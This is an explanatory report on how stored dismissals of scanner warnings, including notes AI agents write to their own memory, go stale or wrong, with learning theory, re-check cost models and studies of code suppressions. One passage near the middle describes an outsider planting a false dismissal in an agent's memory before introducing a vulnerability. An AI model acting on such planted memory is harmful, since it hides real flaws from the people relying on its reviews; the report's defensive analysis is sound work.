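# Stored dismissals in AI agent memory: how "not a problem" records entrench mistakes, and when they should expire

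## What a stored dismissal is and how it can be wrong

A stored dismissal is a record that someone examined a warning, or a class of warnings, and judged it not to be a problem. Programmers keep these records for warnings from code-checking tools, security staff keep them for network alarms, and AI agents that do either job now write them for their own later use. The record saves work each time the warning comes back, but it also keeps people from looking again, which does harm if the judgement is wrong or becomes wrong.

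### Findings, false positives and benign triggers

A finding is a warning, raised by a scanner, a detection rule or an agent, that someone must judge. Many findings about software come from static analysis, which checks source code for defects without running it. When used for security, it is called static application security testing (SAST). Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* that these tools warn too often because they overestimate what a program can do. This helps them avoid missing defects, but they also warn about paths that no actual run would follow. Such a warning is a false positive, a finding that reports a problem where there is none. The opposite error is a missed problem, or false negative, which is a real defect that the tool never reported, or that it reported and someone dismissed.

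Findings also come from live network activity, which a security operations centre (SOC) monitors and investigates. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs and found that they used "false positive" for two different things. Some alarms go off with no security event behind them. Others are benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched what it was looking for but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One interviewee described a rule that detects outdated versions of Java, in companies that knowingly run a lot of them. The difference matters once someone records the verdict, because the first kind usually points to a fault in the rule, while dismissing a benign trigger relies on a fact about the organisation that can change even if the rule doesn't.

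An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file reader or a scanner. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and each new session starts without the text from the last one. Agent memory is text or data that an agent saves in one session and reads in later ones. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) calls this long-term memory, to distinguish it from short-term memory, which holds the state of the current session. A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Memory can be simple. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads files of instructions that people wrote and notes that Claude wrote for itself, and one line in such a file is enough to store a dismissal.

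### The case for remembering

Most findings are harmless, but someone has to spend time establishing that. Du and colleagues worked with 433 warnings about three common bug types in the advertising software of Tencent, a Chinese internet company. Reviewers there had found 328 of them false. Inspecting a warning by hand takes 10 to 20 minutes on average, so the false ones alone would take about 55 to 110 hours. If nobody kept the verdicts and the scanner raised the same warnings next month, reviewers would have to spend those hours again to reach the same conclusions.

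Checking alarms takes attention as well as money. Alahmadi and colleagues describe it as tedious work that can burn analysts out and eventually desensitise them. They open with the US retailer Target, where a new detection system in 2013 spotted malware that attackers had installed to steal customers' card data. The security operations centre in Bangalore passed the alarm to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. Nobody can show that fewer alarms would have changed the outcome at Target, but a sound dismissal can help a team catch attacks because it spares analysts from re-reading known noise and leaves them more attention for alarms like that one.

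Du and colleagues report that a language model's verdict costs between $0.0011 and $0.12 per warning, so rechecking all 328 would cost less than $40 even at the top of the range. For findings of this sort, that removes most of the financial argument for never rechecking. Stored verdicts would still save people some reading. A technique that combined static analysis with a model eliminated 94 to 98% of the false positives, which would leave roughly 7 to 20 of the 328 for people to read each time.

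### What the record contains

In an invented example, a company keeps its web shop's code in one repository, and an agent reviews the static scanner's findings there. The scanner flags a command injection in a script called tools/thumbnail.py. The script inserts a file name into a system command and runs it, so anyone who controls the file name can add commands of their own. The agent searches for other code that calls the script and finds none. Only developers run it, by hand, on their own machines, where they can already run any command they want. The agent judges the finding harmless and saves a note: "Only developers run the scripts under tools/. Ignore command-injection findings there."

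Real notes look much like this one. *Inside the AI Memories Security Teams Are Writing* (2026), by the scanner company Semgrep, analyzes thousands of notes on the company's platform. The largest group (25.6%) concerned code that never runs in production. One example it prints covers scripts that set up a developer's local environment.

A complete record of a dismissal would have eight parts. The agent in the example knew most of them and saved few.

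| Part | What the agent knew | What it saved |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Command injection in tools/thumbnail.py | No mention of that file |
| Verdict | Not a problem | "Ignore" |
| Reason | Only developers run this script | Only developers run the scripts under tools/ |
| Evidence | A search that found no calling code | Nothing |
| Who judged | The agent itself | Nothing |
| Date | The day of the review | Nothing |
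| Scope | One finding in one script | All command-injection findings under tools/, present and future |
| Expiry | None set | Nothing |

Formal systems do better, though unevenly. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format lets a software supplier, or anyone else, state that a known vulnerability does not affect a product. *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), requires an author, one vulnerability, at least one product, a status, a version number, and the dates of first issue and last update. A "not affected" status also requires a reason, either one of five standard ones or a free-text explanation. Notes on how the author determined the status are optional, and the listed elements do not include an expiry date.

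The evidence for a dismissal tends to be optional. *Resolving code scanning alerts*, a user guide from the code-hosting service GitHub, explains that users must give a reason when they dismiss an alert but can choose whether to add a comment giving the context. Without provenance, the link from a stored conclusion back to its evidence, a later reader must either believe the record or investigate again from scratch. Review can be optional too. On the mailing list for SARIF, a file format for static-analysis results, Golding gave suppressions three possible statuses ("accepted", "underReview" and "rejected") and made "accepted" the default.

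"Closed" can mean several things, so verdicts need some care. Microsoft made a closing reason mandatory in its product for security operations centers, and it separated "suspicious but expected" (the benign trigger) from faults in the alert's logic. Expiry is rarer. In Microsoft's Sentinel, exceptions that analysts create from an incident expire after 24 hours unless someone sets a later time. GitHub deletes a fact from the memory of its Copilot agents after 28 days without use.

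### Hard filters and notes in context

The damage a wrong record does depends on how it affects later findings. A hard filter removes a finding before anyone sees it. The common forms are suppressions, which are instructions in code or configuration that stop a tool from reporting certain findings, and baselines, which are saved lists of existing findings that later scans leave out so that only new ones appear. Dismissing an alert on GitHub also works as a filter. According to GitHub's guide, "the same code won't generate an alert" the next time the scan runs.

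Some products keep a record of dismissed findings. Palo Alto Networks' *Developer suppressions* describes a scanner that still creates the finding but marks it as suppressed, so it leaves the working queue but stays visible for audit. For someone working through the queue, this has about the same effect as deletion, and the record makes a difference only if somebody later reviews the suppressed list.

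When a dismissal is stored as a note in a model's context, the software shows the model both the note and the finding, and the model gives the verdict. Anthropic describes Claude Code's memory as "context, not enforced configuration", and directs users to a separate mechanism if they need to block an action regardless of what the model decides. A model can therefore overrule a note if it sees something that contradicts it, but it often sees little. For each finding, Semgrep's model receives only what the company lists: the rule, the matched code, several surrounding lines, examples from a security knowledge base, earlier fixes for similar issues, and the customer's notes.

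### The tools/ example, eight months later

A developer now wants the shop to make thumbnails when customers upload pictures, so they add a line to server/upload.py that imports the existing function from tools/thumbnail.py. The file name then comes from whoever uploads the picture, and a stranger can put a command in it that the shop's server will run. Nothing under tools/ has changed, and the scanner still attaches its warning to the same line of the same script.

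Suppose the company had turned the dismissal into a hard filter. If the filter compared only the flagged code, it would still suppress the warning, because that code is the same and the danger came from a different file. The agent reviewing the change would see an ordinary import line and no findings, and would approve it. Its report would contain no warning, so the person reading it would have nothing to question.

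With a note, the agent receives both the warning and the earlier dismissal. If it has only the narrow view that Semgrep describes, it sees a few lines of the thumbnail script, which don't show that the server now imports it, and a note that answers the one open question. A verdict of "harmless" is reasonable on that evidence but wrong. An agent that can search the whole repository would find the import with one search for the script's name, but the note gives it a reason not to search.

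Better retrieval would not filter out an outdated dismissal. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for tracing which memories new evidence undermines, notes that an outdated memory can remain highly relevant to the task and so keep being retrieved. For example, an outdated note about command injection under tools/ would still match a command-injection finding there about as well as any text could.

### Four ways of being wrong

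The note in the example is a stale record, meaning that it was right when the agent wrote it but a later change made it wrong. Reviewing the original search would not expose the error, because the search was sound when the agent ran it. Some reasons for dismissal are more likely to go stale than others. One of the standard VEX reasons is that the program never executes the vulnerable code, which is close to the agent's reasoning about tools/. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), a guide to those reasons, warns readers not to assume a single path of execution and says VEX statuses are not intended to be "a discussion-ending declaration".

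The same guide requires that neither an attacker nor the user be able to switch off built-in protections. The "Mitigated" label in GitHub's *Code scanning adds a mitigated alert dismissal reason* (2026) is looser. It applies when the vulnerability remains in the code but an outside control, such as a firewall or a network policy, reduces the risk. The person who later edits the firewall may never have seen the alert, and no change in the repository will show when the dismissal stopped being true. Other dismissals have an end date that is known in advance. Microsoft gives the example of maintenance work, which sets off alerts that would be real incidents at any other time.

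A dismissal can also be wrong from the start. The agent's search might have missed a nightly job on the server that already ran the thumbnail script on customers' files. Tencent guards against such mistakes with two rounds of review by different people, and a developer who calls a warning false has to write down why. Du and colleagues think it highly unlikely that real bugs slipped through, and they found no errors when they double-checked the review forms. An agent that writes its own notes has no second reviewer unless someone provides one.

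A record's scope is the set of present and future findings it covers, and it can be wider than the evidence supports. The agent examined one script but wrote a rule for a folder. Even without the import, its note would have covered a script that someone added the following year for the server's use. This is hard to avoid because broader records save more work. Semgrep advises customers against notes that fit only the original finding. In its example, a remark that one function is unreachable "in this use case" becomes a rule that functions called through a certain framework's generated methods are safe. Semgrep's *Imagine zero false positive SAST* describes one such note that marked 580 findings as false positives, out of more than 3,000 that a single rule had returned. Palo Alto Networks instead advises confining each suppression to the smallest piece of code and reviewing it regularly.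 Both recommendations are reasonable, because a narrower record saves less work but also carries less risk.

Finally, someone who benefits from a dismissal may plant it. An outsider who wants to break into the web shop could get the tools/ sentence into a document that the agent reads and copies into memory, and only then propose the import. GitHub (2026), in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, names "outdated, incorrect, or even maliciously injected memories" as its biggest concern. Its engineers seeded repositories with false facts whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code, and in every test case the agents checked the citations and corrected the memories. That is encouraging, but those false facts contradicted the existing code. Checking citations would be much less likely to catch a planted dismissal that agrees with the current code and becomes false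 only with the attacker's next change.

People can also have non-criminal motives for dismissing a warning. A developer with a release due on Friday, for example, has a reason to judge the warning harmless. Semgrep can turn the developer's explanation for the dismissal into a suggested note, and if an administrator approves it, the note will remain after the release.

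## Theory: why a wrong dismissal outlasts a wrong alarm

A reviewer gets one-sided feedback when it learns the truth after calling a finding a real problem but not after dismissing one. Suppose the agent at the web shop calls the thumbnail warning a real problem when it isn't. A developer opens the script, finds after a quarter of an hour that nobody outside the company can reach it, and corrects the error. If the agent instead calls the warning harmless when it isn't, nobody opens the script, so nobody finds the fact that would correct the agent.

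Errors accumulate this way even when the miss rate is modest. A team that receives 1,000 new findings a month, 10 of them real, and misses one real problem in ten will wrongly dismiss one real problem a month. January's wrong alarms are gone by February, but the missed problems remain, so after three years the stored dismissals include 36 of them, unless someone has happened to rewrite the code. Feedback on these dismissals tends to come late, for instance when an outside researcher reports the flaw or an attacker uses it, and an attack also does damage.

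### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) studies a learning program that accepts or rejects each item in a series and gets feedback only on the items it accepts. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) explains the name. The learner tastes or discards each apple, and it makes a mistake if it tastes a rotten one or discards a good one, but it never finds out whether the apples it discarded were good. The paper gives spam filtering as a practical example, because people often don't check the mail that a filter has set aside. For security findings, tasting an apple corresponds to investigating a finding, and a good apple corresponds to a real problem.

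The theory counts mistakes over T items that an adversary may choose. In the simplest setting, called realizable, some rule in a known class labels every item correctly, and the learner has to find it. Helmbold and colleagues started from a learner that makes at most M₊ wrong acceptances and M₋ wrong rejections when it sees the correct label after every item. They converted it into a learner for one-sided feedback, whose expected number of mistakes is at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋).

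The square root arises because the learner has to taste some apples that look bad. If it tastes a random fraction p of them, it wastes up to pT tastes over T apples. Each wrong belief lasts for about 1/p more errors before a taste exposes it, so M₋ wrong beliefs add about M₋/p errors. The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest at p = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T·M₋). For 10,000 findings and one wrong belief, p is 1%, and the learner can expect up to about 100 wasted investigations and 100 misses. With full feedback, the same belief would have caused one mistake.

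An agent that always obeys its stored dismissals never looks again (p = 0), so only the number of times the problem comes back limits its mistakes. The standard count is also too lenient for security, because it weights a wasted look and a missed problem equally. If a miss counts 100 times as much as a wasted look, the same balancing raises p from 1% to 10%, which means about 1,000 extra looks and 10 misses.

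The difficulty of the task depends on which label is rare. Raman and colleagues compare two classes. In the first, the learner should accept everything except a single unknown item. If it accepts everything, it makes only one mistake, which identifies that item. In the second, the learner should reject everything except a single unknown item, and its worst-case mistakes grow with √T. Security findings resemble the second class, since most are harmless and the exceptions are the ones that matter. Raman and colleagues also proved that, for any class, when some rule in the class fits every item, worst-case mistakes either stay constant, grow with √T or grow in proportion to T. The √T case doesn't exist with full feedback. When no rule fits every item, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule still grows at roughly √T for learnable classes.

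Most of these learners choose at random which unpromising items to taste. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives the first widely applicable learner that uses no randomness, though for some classes it makes slightly more mistakes. A fixed rule for when to look again can therefore work, at least in this model, but the learner still has to look again sometimes.

### Selective labels

A team that wants to measure the quality of its dismissals runs into the same gap. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released that defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases. In security, a team knows the outcomes only for findings that somebody investigated. It can work out from its own files how many of its alarms were wrong, but not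 what share of real problems it missed, however many years the files cover.

Statisticians can often repair a skewed sample by weighting. If people investigate one in ten findings of some type, each investigated finding counts as ten. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains why this often fails here. Weighting requires every type of case to have some chance of investigation, an assumption called positivity. If a type has no chance of investigation, there are no investigated cases to weight, and any estimate for that type is extrapolation. If the agent obeys the note about tools/, everything the note covers has no chance of investigation.

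De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff screen out some calls and then don't see the outcomes of those calls. In one experiment, they constructed the labels so that the calls staff confidently screened out were harmless. A model trained only on the other calls performed badly on the screened-out ones, and a test restricted to calls with observed outcomes did not reveal the problem. They propose treating the experts' verdict as the truth wherever experts almost always agree. This is sensible if the agreement comes from knowledge, but they leave the case where it comes from a shared misconception to later work.

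Using an agent's log to correct its stored dismissals is circular, because the log repeats those dismissals. If an agent records a dismissal and fifty later sessions follow it, the log contains fifty-one matching verdicts, all based on a single check. If the dismissal was wrong, training or tuning the next reviewer on that log will teach it the same mistake, with what appears to be strong support.

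Lakkaraju and colleagues use disagreement between decision-makers instead. Their method, contraction, starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, since the court knows what happened to all of them. The algorithm being tested then picks the riskiest of these defendants to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the researchers compare the two failure rates. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls this a heuristic that draws on near-random assignment of cases to judges who differ in leniency. A security team could try the same with analysts who differ in caution, if findings reach them more or less at random. Ten sessions of one agent reading one memory file vary much less in this way.

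Without such variation, a team can often only put limits on the error. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from consulting for a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed which was right when a human officer approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, but there were no records when the officer refused a loan that the system would have approved. Among findings, the uncertain cases are those that the old reviewer dismissed and a new one would flag. If there are 200 of them, the old reviewer missed between 0 and 200 problems there, and someone has to investigate to narrow the range. Findings that both reviewers dismiss cancel out of the comparison, although both may have missed something.

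*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only a range when the decision-maker may have seen things nobody recorded. To give an exact answer, it assumes that, among cases with the same recorded features, the choice of which to label is unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of case has a real chance of being labeled. Random re-checks of dismissals would satisfy both conditions by design.

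### The hot stove effect

*On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa) traces the effect's name to Mark Twain, who observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) uses the idea to explain why organisations seem averse to risk and novelty. People repeat what has worked, so they keep using an option that looks better than it is and discover the mistake, but they drop an option that looks worse than it is and stop learning about it. A detection rule that fires on five harmless events in its first week may come to be ignored in the same way, even if its long-run record would have been good.

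The bias arises even when learners merely sample less after bad results rather than stop sampling entirely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) works through a case where payoffs vary around a true mean of zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected average of all the observed payoffs is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below zero. Ten more observations shrink a first average of +1 to about 0.17 on average, whereas one more shrinks a first average of −1 only to about −0.67.

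Denrell proves that the downward bias holds for any payoff distribution if the observations are independent and the size of the second sample strictly increases with the average of the first. A hard filter stops an agent from checking the findings it covers at all. A note in a model's context may only make the model check them less carefully, but Denrell's result suggests that this could be enough for the model to keep underrating them.

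Careful reasoning only partly helps. Bayesian learners update their beliefs by the rules of probability and so give small samples less weight, which makes their estimates unbiased on average. With normal distributions, though, most of them still end up with estimates below the overall mean, balanced by a minority with high estimates. In Denrell's model, the bias in simple averages fades as observations accumulate. The theory is about average payoffs, so it applies better to a class of findings than to a single yes-or-no verdict.

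Denrell and March also found that slower learning, less precise learning and less reliable recall reduce the bias, but they also keep the learner longer with options that really are bad. An expiry date on a dismissal is a deliberate form of unreliable recall. It gives wrongly dismissed findings another chance, but someone has to read a lot of noise again.

### Repeated looks at the same finding

Suppose a scanner flags a real problem at every scan, and a reviewer misses it with probability 0.1 at each look. If five looks are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If the reviewer stores the first verdict and everyone follows it, nobody looks again, and the chance stays at 0.1 however many scans follow. After five scans, the problem is 10,000 times as likely to remain missed as it would be if the reviewer had looked each time.

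In practice, looks are rarely that independent. A reviewer who skips a line by accident may well notice it next time. Other misses are systematic and recur at every look, because the reviewer doesn't know the attack or never sees the file that would reveal it. If half of all misses are systematic, 5% of real problems escape every look, and each of the remaining 95% escapes any single look with a probability of about 0.053, so the overall miss rate for one look is still 0.1.

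| Looks | All independent | Half of misses systematic | First verdict stored and obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0501 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0500 | 0.1 |

With systematic misses, the floor is about 0.05. The second look gets most of the way to it, and further looks of the same kind achieve almost nothing. To get below the floor, a team needs a different kind of look, such as one by a person, by a different model, or by the same model with access to the whole repository, as the thumbnail example required. Experiments covered later show that repeated verdicts from language models are not independent, so the middle column is a better guide than the first.

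More looks also produce more wrong alarms. If a reviewer wrongly flags a harmless finding with probability 0.1 at each look, and one flag is enough to reopen it, five independent looks will reopen 41% of harmless findings. Investigation will correct those errors, but it takes work.

### How often to re-check

The re-check interval that costs least lies between every scan and never. To find it, a team needs the cost c of one re-check, the rate λ at which dismissals go stale, and the expected loss L per year while a dismissal is wrong. For example, if a break-in would cost $200,000 and the flaw creates a 5% chance of one in a year, L is $10,000.

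Let T be the number of years between re-checks. Re-checking then costs c/T a year. A dismissal goes stale during any one interval with probability of about λT, and on average this happens halfway through, so the dismissal stays wrong for T/2 years and costs LT/2. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of λLT²/2 per interval, or λLT/2 per year. The total yearly cost is

c/T + λLT/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives −c/T² + λL/2 = 0, and therefore

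T = √(2c/(λL)).

If a person does each re-check at c = $50, with λ = 0.1 (about one dismissal in ten goes stale each year) and L = $10,000, the best interval is 0.316 years, or about 115 days. The total cost is about $316 a year, half for re-checks and half for expected losses. If an agent can do the same re-check for $0.50, the best interval falls to about 12 days and the total to about $32 a year. Re-checks that are 100 times cheaper should happen 10 times as often. These inputs are illustrative, and L in particular will vary a lot between findings. With L = $100 and the $0.50 re-check, the best interval is again about 115 days.

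Barlow, Hunter and Proschan's "Optimum Checking Procedures" (1963) addresses the same problem in equipment whose failure stays hidden until someone inspects it. A later paper, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, simplifies the mathematics by treating frequent checks as a continuous rate that can vary over time. If λ changes, balancing the same two costs at each moment gives a rate of √(λL/(2c)) checks a year. So a team whose dismissals go stale four times as fast as usual during a code rewrite should check twice as often. The paper also gives a minimax solution, which limits the worst-case cost when the probability of failure is unknown.

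The approximation fails when dismissals are likely to go stale well within one interval. For c = $50, λ = 2 and L = $100, the formula gives an interval of about 258 days, but λT is then 1.4, which can't be a probability. If dismissals go stale at random at a constant rate, an exact calculation shows that this schedule costs about $117 a year, while never re-checking costs at most $100. Whenever c is at least L/λ, periodic re-checks cost more than they save.

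The formula also assumes that every re-check is right. If each re-check independently has a 10% chance of missing a stale dismissal, the dismissal stays wrong for 0.61T on average instead of 0.5T, and the best interval in the $50 example shortens from 115 days to about 104. Systematic misses are worse, because a re-check that can't detect the problem wastes money at any interval.

Dismissals that were wrong from the start aren't counted in λ. In the $50 example, leaving such a dismissal in place until the first scheduled re-check costs an expected $3,160 or so. An immediate second look would be worth its $50 if more than about 1.6% of new dismissals were wrong and the second look reliably caught them.

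Finally, a constant λ implies that changes arrive at a steady rate. In practice, a release may change half the codebase in a week, and then nothing changes for two months. Reopening a dismissal when its evidence changes could work better than any fixed schedule, but someone has to know which changes are relevant, and in the thumbnail example the relevant change was in a different folder.

### What a sampled audit can find

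In a sampled audit, a team re-checks a random selection of its dismissals to estimate how many are wrong. The team described at the start of the section, with 10 real problems in 1,000 findings and one of them missed, would have about 0.1% of its dismissals wrong. A random sample of 100 dismissals would have a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, chance of including at least one wrong one. The team would need a sample of about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Re-checking that many would take one person 500 to 1,000 hours at the 10 to 20 minutes per warning that Du and colleagues reported.

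A clean sample is weak evidence. If 100 re-checks find no errors, the team can rule out only error rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. Among 10,000 dismissals, nearly 300 could still be wrong.

These figures also depend on the auditor recognising the errors in the sample. Suppose the audit repeats the original kind of check and, as in the table, half of all misses are systematic. That kind of check has already missed the problem behind every wrong dismissal in the sample, so these problems are more likely than others to be ones it always misses. Repeating it would catch only about 47% of them. The audit would then report less than half the true error rate, and the sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error would grow from about 3,000 to about 6,300.

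Sampling by risk can find wrong dismissals much more efficiently. Suppose 10 of 10,000 dismissals are wrong, and a risk score puts 8 of those 10 into a group of 1,000. A sample of 100 from that group has about a 55% chance of finding an error, and about 370 re-checks raise the chance to 95%. The score might use the record's age, the finding's severity or the dismissal's breadth.

But the team learns nothing about the other 9,000 dismissals, which contain two errors in this example, and it can no longer estimate the overall error rate. If the people who designed the score share a blind spot with the people who wrote the dismissals, the audit will keep missing the same errors. This is the positivity problem again, since some dismissals have no chance of being reviewed again.

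A compromise is to use 80 of the 100 re-checks on the risky group and 20 on the rest. The chance of finding an error falls only from 55% to 48%, and every dismissal now has some chance of being re-checked. The team can then estimate the overall error rate by weighting each sampled item by the inverse of its selection probability, as De-Arteaga and colleagues do. The estimate will be rough, because each sampled item represents 12.5 dismissals in the risky group but 450 in the rest, so a single error among those 20 would add 450 to the estimated total number of errors.

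Choosing which item to judge next helps more when the errors have something in common. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that can see all n items and makes this choice itself. In the realizable setting, choosing can keep worst-case mistakes constant or at most logarithmic in n for some classes of rules. For others, mistakes still grow at about √n or in proportion to n. Choosing helps least when a large set of items may contain no good item or just one, which could be any of them, because rejecting one item then rules out none of the others. It would help more with wrong dismissals that come from one overbroad note, because finding one points to the rest. Unrelated oversights would be closer to the case where choosing helps least.

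### Inputs that need measurement

Theory can't supply values for λ, L or the share of systematic misses. A team could estimate λ by judging a batch of old dismissals twice, once on the original evidence and once on today's, and counting those that were right then but are wrong now. Estimating L requires a guess about attackers as well as about the damage. To estimate the share of systematic misses, the team would need to put the same findings through a different and preferably stronger kind of review, which still wouldn't reveal misses common to both reviews.

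Rough values of λ and L are often good enough, because the interval depends on their square root. If a team's estimate of λL is wrong by a factor of 4, its interval is wrong by a factor of 2 and its total cost is 25% above the minimum. An error by a factor of 10 raises the cost by about 74%. The share of misses that are systematic needs a more accurate estimate. If that share is 90% instead of 50%, a second look of the same kind lowers the chance of a miss only from 0.1 to about 0.09, and more looks of that kind won't bring it below that.

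## Code repositories: what happens to suppressed warnings over the years

Version control keeps every past state of a project's code, including its warning suppressions. Researchers can therefore look at the code as it was when someone silenced a warning and check what the same suppression hides years later, which is much harder with most other stored dismissals.

### How tools match a suppression to a warning

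A static analyser identifies a warning by its file, its line number and the name of the check that raised it. A suppression contains similar details, and the tool applies it to every warning that matches them. The narrowest suppression is usually a comment on the flagged line. In Pylint, a Python checker, adding `# pylint: disable=invalid-name` to a line turns off warnings about badly formed names on that line. At the start of a function, class or file, the same comment covers everything inside.

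Other tools suppress warnings at different scopes. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an AI agent that fixes or suppresses warnings from SonarQube, a code-quality scanner. In Java code, the agent can add a comment that silences every warning on one line, or an annotation that silences one rule throughout a method or class. Its prompt recommends the line comment because a wide annotation may also hide warnings in code added later. But the line comment applies to all rules, so if someone later edits that line and creates a security flaw, SonarQube won't report it.

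Programmers can also write suppressions as rules in a configuration file. In FindBugs and its successor SpotBugs, two Java checkers, a rule names a kind or category of warning and can be limited to one class, method or field. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) searched 1,425 Java projects that refer to these tools and found such rules in 168 and suppressing annotations in 91. Of the suppressions in configuration files, 41% covered a class, 35% a method, and about a fifth a whole package or project. Annotations were narrower, but 87% still covered a method or class. Most of these suppressions therefore also apply to code added later within their scope.

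PVS-Studio's manual page *Baselining analysis results (suppressing warnings for existing code)* (2026) illustrates when to use a baseline with a team that adopts the scanner on an old project, gets a large number of warnings, and decides to check only new code and return to the rest later. Nobody has judged the old warnings, but the baseline hides them as if someone had. An ignore list is more selective. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) describes a process in which someone judges an issue to be a false positive, its identifier goes on the list, and the tool stops flagging it.

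Baselines and ignore lists need an identifier for each warning that survives ordinary editing. Line numbers are unsuitable because adding one line at the top of a file changes the number of every line below it. Tools can instead compute a fingerprint, a short code derived from features of the warning such as its kind and the surrounding text. Li and Yang (2022) describe one version in *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings*. It splits the flagged code into words and symbols, computes one value from the first few and another from the rest, and treats two warnings as the same if either value matches. An edit that changes both values breaks the match, and two different warnings on identical code can share a fingerprint.

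### How edits break or redirect a match

Li and Yang tested a leading method for tracking warnings from one version of a program to the next. The method tries to match warnings first by exact details, then by approximate location, then by identical code, and finally by fingerprint. They checked by hand 3,451 warnings that the method had labelled as removed or new in four large Java projects, and found that 1,174 (34%) were old warnings that were still there.

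That is the error rate among apparent changes. The rate among all warnings is much lower because the sample left out the warnings that the method had matched, which are the great majority. In one version of the JClouds project, exact comparison alone produced 3,137 of the 3,163 matches.

Renaming caused 437 of the errors. In one case, a programmer renamed a test method from shouldClloseOpenIterators to shouldCloseOpenRange, and the tracking method lost track of a warning about a repeated piece of text inside the test. If someone had dismissed that warning, it would come back as new. Reviewing it again would waste a few minutes, but it would also give the finding an unplanned second look.

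Another 366 errors came from code that moved without changing. One test file had three similar statements on lines 201, 203 and 205, each with the same kind of warning. An edit pushed them down to lines 205, 207 and 209. The method looked for exact matches first, so it paired the old third warning with the new first one, since both were on line 205. Li and Yang were studying warnings in general, but if a team had dismissed only the third warning, this error would make the dismissal hide the first, which nobody had judged. Li and Yang's own method detects renaming and chooses the best pairing for all the warnings together, and it raised the share of correct labels from 64% to 90%.

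AI code scanners have similar problems. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, read the source code of 12 open-source scanners and found that one matches new findings to stored ones by type and title alone. When it finds a match, it keeps the old status, such as "fixed" or "false positive". If a developer fixes a bug in spring and someone reintroduces it in autumn, the report leaves it out and the scan ends as a success.

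Two other scanners reuse results from old scans that found nothing wrong. One stores its model's verdicts indefinitely and can return them for unchanged code even after its developers have improved the scanner. The other has an option to resume a batch, which skips any repository that already has a results file, even if the repository has since become vulnerable. Evron shows that such faults exist in real products but makes no claim about how common they are, and the study does not establish how many bugs they have hidden.

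### Ten Python projects followed through their histories

The most detailed evidence on how suppressions age comes from Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*. They started with 281 popular open-source Python projects and kept the 46 that use Pylint, totaling about 6.7 million lines of code. The newest versions contained 7,357 suppressions, or 1.1 per 1,000 lines. Fourteen projects had none, and one project, salt, had 3,200.

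To follow suppressions over time, the researchers randomly chose ten of these projects from those with enough suppressions and a long enough history of commits (saved sets of changes). For up to 1,000 consecutive commits per project, they listed every suppression that was deleted or remained at the end. They then used the version-control system's record of each line to find the commit that had added each suppression. They checked 20 of the resulting suppression histories by hand, and all were correct.

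The number of suppressions generally grew. The project buildbot started with none and reached 157. Some increases were sudden, as when the dvc developers worked through their warnings and added 55 suppressions in one commit. Sudden decreases often had little to do with the suppressions themselves. The dgl developers deleted 199 files, which cut the count from 530 to 230. The kedro developers switched to a different checker and removed many of the comments meant for Pylint, which cut the count from 290 to 105.

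Suppressions tended either to disappear within months or to stay for a long time. More than 800 lasted less than 309 days, but in August 2023 yapf still had suppressions from April 2015, although the project had been under active development throughout. For suppressions still present at the end of the study, the measured lifetime is only a minimum.

Hu and colleagues also examined 23 commits that removed suppressions. In nine, the removal was a side effect of a larger change. In eight, the suppression no longer hid anything, and in five the developers had fixed the underlying problem. For none of these 22 commits was the stated reason that someone had re-examined a dismissal and found it wrong. The sample is small, but the result fits the theory that wrong dismissals rarely produce the feedback that would correct them.

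### Half of the suppressions hid nothing

To find out what each suppression was hiding, Hu and colleagues then used a Pylint option that prints every suppressed warning with the line of the comment responsible. They ran it on the newest studied version of each of the ten projects and linked every suppression to its warnings. They needed Pylint's output because which warnings a comment suppresses depends on how Pylint interprets scopes, not just on where the comment is in the file.

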